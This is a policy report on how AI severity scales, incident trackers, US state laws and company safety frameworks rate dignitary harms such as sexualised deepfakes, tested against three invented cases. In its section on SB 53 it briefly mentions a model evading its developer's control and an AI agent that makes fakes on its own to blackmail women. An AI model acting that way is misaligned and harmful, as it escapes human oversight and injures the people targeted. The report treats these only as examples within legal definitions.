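# Dignitary harms without material consequences in AI risk severity frameworks

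## Dignitary harm and severity scoring explained

A dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing or to their control over themselves, such as humiliation, degradation or a violation of consent, whether or not it has other consequences. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made some of these injuries easy to inflict. Anyone with a few photographs of a colleague can now produce a realistic nude image of her, and she may never find out.

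Over the same years, researchers, companies and governments have drawn up severity scales for AI, which rate how bad a harm is on ordered levels, often 1 to 5. Deaths, injuries and sums of money define many of these levels. The picture of the colleague causes no deaths or financial losses, so its place on such a scale is unclear. It is an open question whether the people who use these scales systematically give such harms too little weight.

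### What makes a harm dignitary

People today mostly use "human dignity" for a basic worth or status that belongs to everyone equally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, though the word long had to do with rank and honour. Both meanings apply to *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, an American case that Gregory Keating retold in a 2018 review for the law journal Jotwell. A white maître d' snatched a plate from a Black patron's hand while throwing him out of the restaurant because of his race. The wrong doesn't depend on physical injury or financial loss. In Keating's reading, the touching was offensive because it expressed contempt and asserted a superior racial status.

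The definition of dignitary harm also includes loss of control over oneself. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes humiliation as both a state of helplessness or insignificance and a loss of autonomy over one's own representation. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) traces violations of dignity to the treatment of people as mere means or objects. It regards consent as crucial but notes that people may not know what they are agreeing to.

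The consequences of the injury are separate from the injury itself. The woman in the picture may become depressed, lose her job or find that friends avoid her. Diagnosed depression and a lost salary are material consequences, meaning bodily injury, lost money, damaged property or a comparable measurable loss. (The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, draws a related line between tangible and intangible harm.) Distress is also a consequence, but it isn't material unless it grows into something like an illness or missed work. Some philosophers would not call an injury with no effects a "harm", but this report uses the word to include such injuries.

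Several published lists of AI harms separate dignitary injury from its effects. *First, Do No Harm* (2023) reproduces a list by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, that has an entry for stigmatisation and dignitary harms alongside physical, economic and reputational ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and counted 475 under "representation, dignity and social identity", with a separate category for damage to mental health. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026) gave non-consensual intimate imagery its own code and gave many of the same attacks a second code for psychological harm.

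*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) includes consequences in its definition of "dignity loss", which it describes as a perceived loss of value or a show of disrespect "resulting in self-sheltering, loss of connections and relationships, and public stigmatisation". Under a literal reading, a woman who was disrespected but whose friends all stood by her has suffered no dignity loss. That probably wasn't the intent, but anyone who sorts incidents by the wording has to check whether the victim lost relationships.

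Sexualised deepfakes, synthetic or altered recordings that show a real person sexually or intimately, are the best-documented AI example. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) separate the harm of making a deepfake from the harm of sharing it. Damage to reputation requires an audience, since the maker knows the deepfake is fake. The sexual harm can begin when the deepfake is made, because the maker has exploited another person's sexual identity for his own gratification.

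Degrading labels work differently, and often no malicious person is involved. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of an image classifier that puts someone into a group to which they don't belong, without their knowledge or consent, and so takes away some of their ability to identify on their own terms. A photo app that tags a portrait with a slur is a cruder example. Depicting a person or group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases them is called representational harm.

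Imitation can also be a dignitary harm, as when somebody trains a chatbot on a dead woman's messages and makes it grovel or tell obscene jokes in her voice, for her son to find. People used mimicry to humiliate others long before computers. In *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, the sociologist Steven Lukes discusses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's examples, including the "toughening" of Israeli army recruits by mimicking their stammering and vomiting. The dead have also long had some legal protection. Bariach and colleagues begin their legal history of likeness in 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of unauthorised drawings of a famous actress on her deathbed. It is unclear whether the victim in such cases is the dead person or the family, and most severity scales don't help settle the question.

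### How severity scoring works

Most scoring starts from two definitions. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which follows the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts as harm any outcome that is bad for "people and their interests", and takes risk to combine a harm's magnitude with its likelihood. Severity is the magnitude part. (A lot hangs on "interests". If people have an interest in nobody making sexual images of them, the secret deepfake is a harm on this definition. If their interests extend only to things they would notice, it isn't.)

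A severity score from 1 to 5 means little unless raters know what the levels represent, so scale builders attach anchors, which are example outcomes for levels on the scale. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a language model grades the advice that other models give to patients. "Stop your insulin" anchors level 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse anchors level 1. The grader can choose 2 or 4 when an answer falls between anchors.

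Anchoring gets much harder when one scale has to serve for every kind of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, and gave them anchors in ten areas. Five of these cover damage to bodies, finances, property, infrastructure and the environment. The other five are privacy, democratic norms, human and civil rights, unequal treatment, and toxic or malicious content. Three of the ten columns, slightly shortened, look like this:

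| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
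| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to widespread surveillance |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The simplest way to include likelihood is to score it from 1 to 5 and multiply it by severity, so a near-certain harm of severity 2 and an unlikely harm of severity 5 can both score 10. Saeri and colleagues used a finer method, in which each expert spread 100 percentage points over the five severity levels and the researchers averaged the results. These averages do not show how an expert spread the points. An expert who puts 50 points on level 2 and 50 on level 4 has the same mean as one who is sure of level 3, although the first gives a 50% chance to mass casualties. Severity levels are also ranks, so the distance from 3 to 4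 need not equal the distance from 2 to 3. For that reason the medical researchers refused to add scores and took the worst category as the overall result.

A severity scale can build the number of victims into its levels, as in the privacy column above, or score it separately. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), raters give separate scores for a harm's intensity, the number of people it could affect and its plausibility. The choice matters for harms that are bad for each victim but affect victims one at a time. Separate scores let a rater record a grave harm to one person, while a scale with headcount built in may have no level that fits it.

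Organisations can't deal with every risk at once, so they use severity scores to decide which to address first. Under both NIST guidance and the ISO 31000 risk standard, as Saeri and colleagues summarise them, organisations should triage risks, and under ISO 31000 their effort should be proportional to expected harm. Researchers also apply severity scores to past incidents. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, used severity data from an AI incident repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work out priorities for intervention, and found the strongest concentrations in environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. If raters score a type of harm too low, the error carries through to rankings like this one, and then to budgets.

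### Cases A, B and C

Three invented cases make it possible to compare scales, laws and opinions on the same facts.

In Case A, a man uses an AI tool to make an intimate fake of one adult woman he knows. He shows it to nobody, and she doesn't know it exists.

In Case B, the fake reaches 200 of her colleagues. She finds out and is distressed, but she keeps her job and has no diagnosed illness.

In Case C, the same thing as in Case B happens to a million people.

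Case A contains only the violation. Case B adds exposure and distress but still no material consequence. Case C changes only the number of victims. It is the least realistic of the three, because among a million people in that position, some would certainly lose jobs or fall ill. The stipulation that none do is meant to keep material losses from influencing anyone's verdict.

Case A has a close real counterpart. In 2025 three people alleged that a law student at the University of Hong Kong had fabricated pornographic deepfakes of at least 20 women, as CBS News reported in *AI-generated porn scandal rocks University of Hong Kong*. A friend had come across the images on his laptop, and no one alleged that he had shared them. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the folder held 25 subfolders, each with a different woman's name, and the oldest files were created at least nine months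 before the friend found them. The university said it had sent the student a warning letter and demanded a formal apology. The accusers complained that the city's criminal law covered only the distribution of intimate images, though the privacy commissioner did open a criminal investigation. The women were in Case A until they learned of the images. A victim can't be asked what she thinks while she is still in Case A, because asking would reveal the images to her.

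### Omission, cap and trade-off rate

A scale can give a harm too little weight in three ways. The division is this report's own and is not established in the literature.

**Omission** means that the scale has no place for the harm. Saeri and colleagues ran into this when they asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems. None of their ten areas allowed for an AI system as a victim, so they told the experts to use the human rights column and adjust. The experts found this difficult, and the researchers warned readers not to take the resulting low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. Sexual degradation and violated consent have no column of their own either. The list of risks that the experts rated gives "creating humiliating or sexual imagery" as one example under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, next to plagiarism and impersonation for money, so an expert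 rating that category may well think of stolen savings instead.

Severity scales can cover dignitary harms. The 2022 proposal *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* includes the statement that an AI system could expose people to humiliation. Assessors first rate how likely this is and then how grave it would be, from minor to catastrophic.

**A cap** means that a framework includes the harm but can't score it above a low level. In Case B, one woman's data falls under "up to 1,000 people" in the table above, so the privacy score stops at level 2 however intimate the material, whereas a single death reaches level 3. The human rights column is stricter, since its anchors from level 2 upwards all refer to thousands of people or more. A sympathetic rater could still reach level 3 under toxic content, because that anchor starts with targeted harassment, although it goes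 on to mention thousands of people.

A scale with several columns implies **trade-off rates** between kinds of harm, because it counts outcomes in the same row as equally bad. A rate is too low when it equates a dignitary harm with too small a material loss. In Case C, which has exactly a million victims, the privacy column puts the harm at level 3, in the same row as a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million, or $1 to $100 per victim. The human rights column could put it at level 4, which is equivalent to $100 to $10,000 per victim. For the single victim in Case B, the privacy column implied $10,000 to $1 million.

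It is very unlikely that anyone on the panel believes a violation loses almost all its weight when a million other people suffer it too. The numbers result from severity bands that widen a hundredfold at a time. Saeri and colleagues concede that their anchors at a given level may not be equivalent, and they moved one financial threshold after pilot tests with six experts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets the exchange rates between harms deliberately. Its six-level scale fixes the number of deaths first and then translates deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms, so that the bottom level corresponds to a bad multi-car crash or a $20 million theft. A Kantian would object to any such equivalence, since Kant held that whatever has dignity has no equivalent and therefore no price.

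None of these features proves that a scale underweights anything. Level 2 in the table also covers severe injuries, and many people might think that about right for Case B. Calling a score too low requires something to compare it with, and no instrument measures true severity. The available comparisons are court awards, public opinion, and reports from the people affected. Courts can compensate only what the law recognises, most survey respondents have never experienced the harm they are rating, and the victims who speak up may differ from those who don't. The three comparisons also test different things. A damages award is in money, so it bears directly on a trade-off rate. A survey in which people rank a deepfake against a burglary or a broken arm is better evidence about a cap. The people affected are probably the most useful source on omission, because they can describe an injury that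 the builders of the scale never thought to include.

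## How AI incident and risk scales rate dignitary harms

Saeri and colleagues adapted the severity table in the previous section from a harm framework by CSET and from a scale that the researcher Simon Mylius had built on CSET's categories. Several of the table's oddities, including the lack of an obvious column for a sexualised deepfake, come from choices CSET made while trying to get consistent data out of news reports.

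### CSET's taxonomies

CSET drew up its first taxonomy in 2021. Its annotators took about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and gave each one an overall severity. Two people classified every incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. Slightly shortened, the definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* are:

| Level | Definition |
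| --- | --- |
| Negligible | Small inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on financial, property, social or political interests or on civil liberties |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant disruption of those interests across a region or country |
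| Critical | Many deaths, or serious disruption across a country or the world |

From "minor" upwards, a near miss gets the same rating as the harm it nearly caused.

None of the five definitions mentions psychological harm, even though the annotators recorded it in 18 incidents, against 17 for physical harm and 12 for financial harm. An annotator rating Case B would have to fit it under some other phrase. The case isn't negligible, because the woman can't easily remedy a fake that 200 colleagues have seen. It is minor if violated consent counts as damage to civil liberties, and it could be moderate if "social interests" includes a person's standing at work. By contrast, a car that almost hits a cyclist is moderate without any interpretation, because that definition covers near injuries.

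The annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear. The 46 negligible ratings are weak evidence about dignitary harm, because many of those incidents may not have hurt anyone much. The annotators confirmed harm in only 41 incidents, called 15 near misses and left 44 unclear. They judged 72 incidents to be accidents, and only 4 to involve a system behaving as someone responsible for it intended or expected. Sexualised deepfakes are deliberate, so the sample probably contained very few.

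CSET changed its approach in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which divided harms into tangible and intangible. A third party can watch tangible harm happen, verify it later and judge it with certainty, as with a broken arm or a lost income. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly, even when its causes and effects can. The paper's example is a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. An onlooker could see the video and the child's tears, but the child might be harmed without crying or without anyone watching.

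CSET has a good practical reason for separating tangible from intangible harms. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed much more about whether an intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, so the broadcast missed the play. Some people would call that a disappointment for the fans, and others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. A count of incidents that depends on this judgment will vary with the person counting. Because CSET separates out the harms that nearly everyone recognises, researchers have at least one set of numbers that different organisations could compare. Hoffmann and Frase don't claim that intangible harms matter less, and they invite users to add categories of both kinds.

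These scales class deepfake pornography as an intangible harm because they locate the harm in its reputational and psychological outcomes. But much about a deepfake is easy to verify. In the Hong Kong case, the files, their dates and the women's names were on a laptop, and each woman could say whether she had consented. An observer can't see how much she suffered. If the harm lies in the violation, it is much easier to verify than distress. People can still disagree about whether a violation with no effects counts as a harm, and more evidence about the incident won't settle that.

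Hoffmann and Frase then built a version of the framework for the AI Incident Database. Under this version, any injury counts as tangible harm, even scraped skin. It covers three types of intangible harm: detrimental content such as hate speech, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They chose these types partly because the types were common in the database and of interest to policymakers, and partly because annotators could assess them with enough certainty. They left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions, so an annotator could record Case B as a rights violation but not as a privacy violation or as distress.

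They also left severity out, planning to add it later together with the spread of a harm, and wrote that research on how to measure both was continuing, "in particular for intangible harm". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which summarise results from the second taxonomy, cover matters like the sector and the system's autonomy, but not severity.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added severity ratings with quantifiable criteria to the ten harm categories that CSET had suggested, five tangible and five intangible. Hoffmann and Frase had named reputational and psychological harm as two more types that users might add, but Mylius did not include them at first. His scale therefore initially had no ratings for the two harms under which CSET had classified deepfake pornography.

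Mylius's tool became the basis of the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates every incident in the AI Incident Database. A language model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms in each category and assigns the type of risk. In a separate call, it rates the severity of the listed harms. This call gets only the structured list, because Mylius found that commentary from the original reports led to misclassifications. That is sensible, but it could affect the ratings for humiliation in particular, because the model might drop a victim's description of what the images did to her as commentary instead of listing it as a harm.

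Mylius checked a sample by hand and estimated that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points in around 20% of incidents. That is a large difference on a five-level scale, where one point separates severe injuries from deaths in the physical column of the Delphi table. Errors were more common in the qualitative categories, where ratings depend on the wording of the reports and where dignitary harms are usually placed. This makes ratings of dignitary harms noisier, but not necessarily too low. Some of the noise comes from the reports themselves. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that uncertainty about what happened, including the extent and severity of harm, is unavoidable.

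The tracker has since grown to about 1,600 incidents, and the company Arcola AI now runs the model. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, with an article on this forthcoming. The initiative's project overview, *How is AI harming us?*, describes systematic validation as unfinished. Matching the agreement between two experts may also be a low bar for intangible harms, since CSET's annotators often disagreed about them.

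The scale now has 13 categories. The new ones are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Adult intimate image abuse has no category of its own, so a sexualised deepfake of an adult has to go under privacy, rights, toxic content or psychological harm, or several of these.

The psychological category is an improvement for Case B because it covers the victim's distress. It doesn't help with Case A, in which the woman feels no distress because she doesn't know what happened. The children's category is named after a kind of abuse, whereas "financial loss" and "physical harm" refer to what the victim loses. A category for adults could also be named after a kind of abuse, but it would be harder to apply because a rater would need to know whether the adult had consented, and news reports may not make that clear.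 That may be one reason the tracker has no such category, though its team hasn't given one.

The tracker's statistics are hard to use here for two reasons. First, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the given type, so a high share of negligible ratings for privacy could mean that most incidents had nothing to do with privacy. Second, the tracker's labels for types of risk, like those in the Delphi study, put sexual imagery in the same group as scams. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident timeline*, that group's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of all reported incidents. Because the label combines them, the rise could come mostly from fake investment adverts or mostly from fake nudes.

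*Harm Severity*, an earlier analysis by the MIT AI Risk Initiative using the ten-category scale, found fewer negligible ratings for toxic and malicious content each year over seven years. At least the scale doesn't give everything in that column the lowest rating. Case A would not appear in these figures, because the database relies on submitted reports and nobody can report a fake that only its maker has seen.

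### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between, so that they can change their minds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. They rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. About 68% of the panel were men, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

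The experts rated each risk over the five years to 2030 in two scenarios, one where organisations and governments carry on as they are and one where they take pragmatic, cost-effective mitigation measures. Under business as usual, the top five risks by average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, all at 3.49 out of 5, then power centralisation at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The panel saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigation, average severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower, but five risks still had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and none had less than 5%.

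This ranking doesn't show how severe experts consider sexualised deepfakes, because it groups them with scams. The published expert comments suggest that few raters had them in mind. Saeri and colleagues chose five excerpts to represent the comments on that category, and none mentions sexual imagery. One expert writes that financial scams alone exceed the catastrophic threshold. Under "exposure to toxic content", one of the five excerpts does mention pornographic material made from images of real people. But that risk is defined in terms of users who see harmful content, so it doesn't mainly cover harm to the person depicted.

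The rule for combining types of harm makes this worse. According to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, experts had to choose the highest level that a risk reached in any column. If scams reach level 5 for financial harm, the whole fraud category is rated level 5, so the rating contains almost no information about how serious the raters think sexualised deepfakes are.

### Scoring Cases A, B and C

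Applying the rubric directly to the three cases avoids the grouping. The scores below follow the anchors' wording as literally as possible and give a range where reasonable raters could disagree. The panel did not rate these cases.

| Rubric column | Case A | Case B | Case C | What decides the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 1 | 1 | 1 | No injuries |
| Infrastructure damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
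| Property damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Financial loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Environmental damage | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Toxic or malicious content | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | Whether one victim is enough for "targeted harassment" |
| Differential treatment | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 to 3 | Whether the rater sees sex discrimination |
| Human and civil rights | 1 | 1 | 3 or 4 | Levels 2 and above refer to thousands of people or more |
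| Democratic norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | No effect on elections or institutions |
| Privacy | 1 or 2 | 2 | 3 | Number of people affected, and whether a fake is "identifiable data" |
| **Highest column** | **1 or 2** | **2 or 3** | **3 or 4** | |

For comparison, one death scores 3, and a loss of exactly $10,000 is on the border between 1 and 2.

This order isn't absurd. Case B ranks below a death unless the rater accepts "targeted harassment", but Case C can rank above one, so the rubric accounts for very large dignitary harms.

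The problem is that privacy and human rights scores rise mainly with the number of victims, while physical and financial scores rise with how much a victim loses. In the physical column, one person can go from a bruise at level 1 to a broken leg at level 2 and death at level 3. In the financial column, one rich person can lose enough to reach level 4. But suppose the fake in Case B is a video that stays online for ten years and reaches the woman's parents and every employer she applies to, though she happens never to lose a job. Her privacy score is still 2, and her human rights score is still 1.

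One of the experts argued that the financial thresholds were too easy to reach, giving the example of 200 graphic designers, each earning $50,000 a year, who lose a year's work to AI. Their combined loss of $10 million is level 3. If the same 200 people were instead the subjects of sexualised deepfakes, the privacy column would put them at level 2, because level 3 starts at 1,000 people. The levels differ because the financial column adds up each person's loss, while the privacy column has no amount per person to add up.

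Saeri and colleagues built the rubric to describe worldwide outcomes over five years, and a level for a single victim would be pointless for that purpose. Scoring one victim tests the structure of the scale and isn't a criticism of how the panel used it. The MIT tracker has the same ten original categories but is meant to rate individual incidents, many of which involve one victim, so this defense doesn't apply to it.

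The rating of Case C also depends on how incidents are counted. If one system made all million fakes, a rater could treat them as one incident at level 3 or 4, but if a million men each made one, they could count as a million separate incidents at level 2. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its tracker doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose grouping incidents that share a root cause within a set period and rating each group as a whole, as EU rules already require banks to do with related IT failures. This would help with repeated abuse on one platform, but not with the single victim in Case B.

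### Whether levels match across columns

Mylius wrote that he did "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories", and that his levels show relative severity within one category. This works for an incident tracker as long as readers compare levels only within a category.

The Delphi study used the highest-column rule to give each risk a single severity. If a risk has levels s₁, …, s₁₀ in the ten columns, its overall severity is max(s₁, …, s₁₀). Taking a maximum only makes sense if a 3 in any column is worse than a 2 in any other. Mylius had declined to claim that levels are equivalent across columns in this way.

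If "casualties" means deaths, the scale's casualty and financial columns are badly mismatched. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths and losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per death. Level 4 ends at a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths and $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. These rates are hard to defend, and Saeri and colleagues don't try to. The mismatch makes it easy for financial losses to get a high rating. A risk that costs the world economy $100 million over five years is "severe" even if it does nothing else, and losses on that scale are common. Dignitary harms would look small by comparison even if their own columns had no flaws.

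The maximum rule helps dignitary harms in one respect. A harm that scored 3 in one column and 1 in the other nine keeps its 3, whereas averaging would reduce it to 1.2. But the rule doesn't raise the rating of a harm that is bad in several ways at once. Gomez and colleagues found this problem when they tested an MIT severity scale on ten incidents. The Grok deepfake incident reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although elsewhere in the paper they rated the same pattern 4 to 5 in aggregate. They concluded that dignity violations and psychological distress don't fit the existing severity descriptions, and that the scale has no way to add up harms across categories.

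They also give a general reason to expect the problem, which is that thresholds suit harms that are easy to count, such as deaths and property damage, better than harms that are diffuse or fall mostly on marginalised groups. They include their own framework in this criticism. It puts deaths and dignity violations on one scale, and they say it isn't value-neutral.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors within a level are not all equal. For example, "authoritarian lock-in" shares level 5 with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They warn that small changes to the anchors could push a risk over or under the 10% line, and that agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study. They also suspect that some experts focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify.

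The experts' comments give that suspicion some support. One expert who rated the loss of human agency and autonomy justified the score with losses of more than $10,000. Another, rating overreliance on AI, used the cost of court filings with invented citations. A third discussed discrimination in terms of lives lost and billions of dollars. There are counterexamples, such as the expert on disinformation who deliberately used the column for democratic norms. And since Saeri and colleagues preferred concrete excerpts, their selection may overrepresent comments with numbers. Still, it's plausible that raters who had to divide 100 points among five levels relied on the column with figures.

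The study provides one check on the rubric, because all the experts also saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most, without using severity levels. Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralisation (23.5%) came top, which fits the severity ranking fairly well. Overreliance and unsafe use does not fit, since it ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. That risk includes emotional dependence on AI and inappropriate relationships with it, and the rubric had no column for psychological harm.

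I would expect that pattern if the rubric omits something experts care about, but there are other explanations. People picked their top concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only within their own expertise, so news coverage may have influenced their choice of top concerns more. A person can also be very concerned about a harm because it's common, without thinking it severe. Saeri and colleagues mention both salience and the limits of the rubric as possible reasons, and their data can't separate them. The gap is a hint that psychological harm may be underweighted, but it isn't direct evidence about violated consent.

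### Other designs

Microsoft's harms modelling template avoids some of these problems by scoring less precisely. It gives "dignity loss" its own row under infringement on human rights, next to privacy loss and liberty loss, and lists emotional or psychological distress under risk of injury. For each row, the assessor considers severity, scale, probability and frequency separately, then gives an overall potential for harm. Keeping scale separate from severity avoids the headcount problem. Case A would have a row even if the woman never finds out.

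In the template's worked example, dignity loss is rated moderate, while distress, privacy loss and manipulation are high and physical damage and economic loss are low. Non-material harms can therefore be rated above material ones. This is one example for one system, and it doesn't show how assessors usually fill in the form. The ratings are qualitative and have no thresholds comparable to "1 to 99 casualties", so two teams could mean quite different things by "moderate". The template fixes the omission of dignitary harms and probably the cap on their severity, but it gives no explicit trade-off rates to check.

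Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the one behind the Lorenz zonoid rankings, argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity numbers are often arbitrary, and that it's nearly impossible to agree on them for harms as different as mental distress and reputational damage. Their method uses only the order of the severity levels, so nobody has to decide how much worse level 4 is than level 3. Annotators tag incidents from a public repository, and an index derived from the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, shows how each type of harm is concentrated across the ordered levels. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, and the ranking stayed stable when the team changed the severity order or added noise to the annotations.

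Dropping the numbers removes the false precision of a rate like $10,000 per death, but somebody still has to decide whether a humiliating fake ranks above or below a small financial loss. If the annotators put it at the bottom, the index will reflect that. Different annotators could change the result. Vei and colleagues want judgements from outside the companies, including from affected users and community representatives, whereas the Delphi panel consisted of AI risk specialists. People who have been the target of a deepfake might order the levels differently, though the team found that rankings barely move under different orderings, which suggests that the choice of annotators may matter less than one would hope.

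The third proposal, from Gomez and colleagues, is to adjust the severity score for the victim's vulnerability. They point out that the same content can harm some people more than others. A sexualised deepfake of a child is legally distinct from one of an adult, and a chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis. AI developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but these classifications don't affect incident severity ratings. Gomez and colleagues give no formula for the adjustment and leave agreement on how to apply it to future work.

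A modifier is more flexible than the tracker's separate category for child sexual abuse because it could apply to any type of harm. It would probably change nothing for the adult woman in the three cases, and it might work against her if raters took vulnerability to mean how badly a person is likely to suffer. A resilient woman would then get a lower score than a fragile one for the same violation, and a woman who never finds out would get the lowest score.

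## Death and damage thresholds in AI laws and company frameworks

The scales in the previous section give every harm at least level 1. A catastrophic threshold is instead a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage that a risk must reach before a law or company framework covers it at all. California's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or injured, so an AI-assisted attack that kills 40 people and injures nobody else falls below it, as does a minor injury to one person.

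A threshold therefore excludes small harms of every kind, including a deepfake of one woman. Enough deaths or financial losses will cross any threshold, but humiliations, however many, can cross one only if its definition of harm includes them.

### The definitions

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, has become the pattern for American law on the most powerful AI models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

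- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Case B, in which 200 colleagues see the fake, isn't on this list because a man directed the tool and threatened nobody. An AI agent that made such fakes on its own and used them to blackmail the women would be on it, since extortion is one of the listed crimes. Even then, the incident would qualify only if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or caused more than $1 billion in damage.

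The 50-person threshold was a drafting choice. A California State Assembly committee analysis, apparently of an earlier draft, puts the line at 100 people. New York's RAISE Act also started with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). After amendments, the two states use the same definition, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027.

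OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main document for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with state and EU law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the old version in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity for the first time.

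Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, sets no numerical thresholds for deaths or damage. It uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and Anthropic covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents. In June, however, Anthropic (2026) recommended that governments adopt a legal definition in line with SB 53's. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also sets no threshold for the number of victims. It describes capabilities, in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, that could raise the risk of severe harm.

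| Document | People | Money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | In use in September 2026, rewrite announced |
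| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | Published May 2026 |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework | No number | No number | Third version, September 2025 |

None of these definitions mentions psychological injury. SB 53 leaves "serious injury" undefined, although other clauses say "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". A lawyer could argue that legislators who wrote "physical" elsewhere must have meant something wider here, or that "serious injury", right after "death", means injury that puts people in hospital. Case B falls outside the definition on either reading, because the victim is distressed but has no diagnosed illness.

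### Why no number of victims is enough

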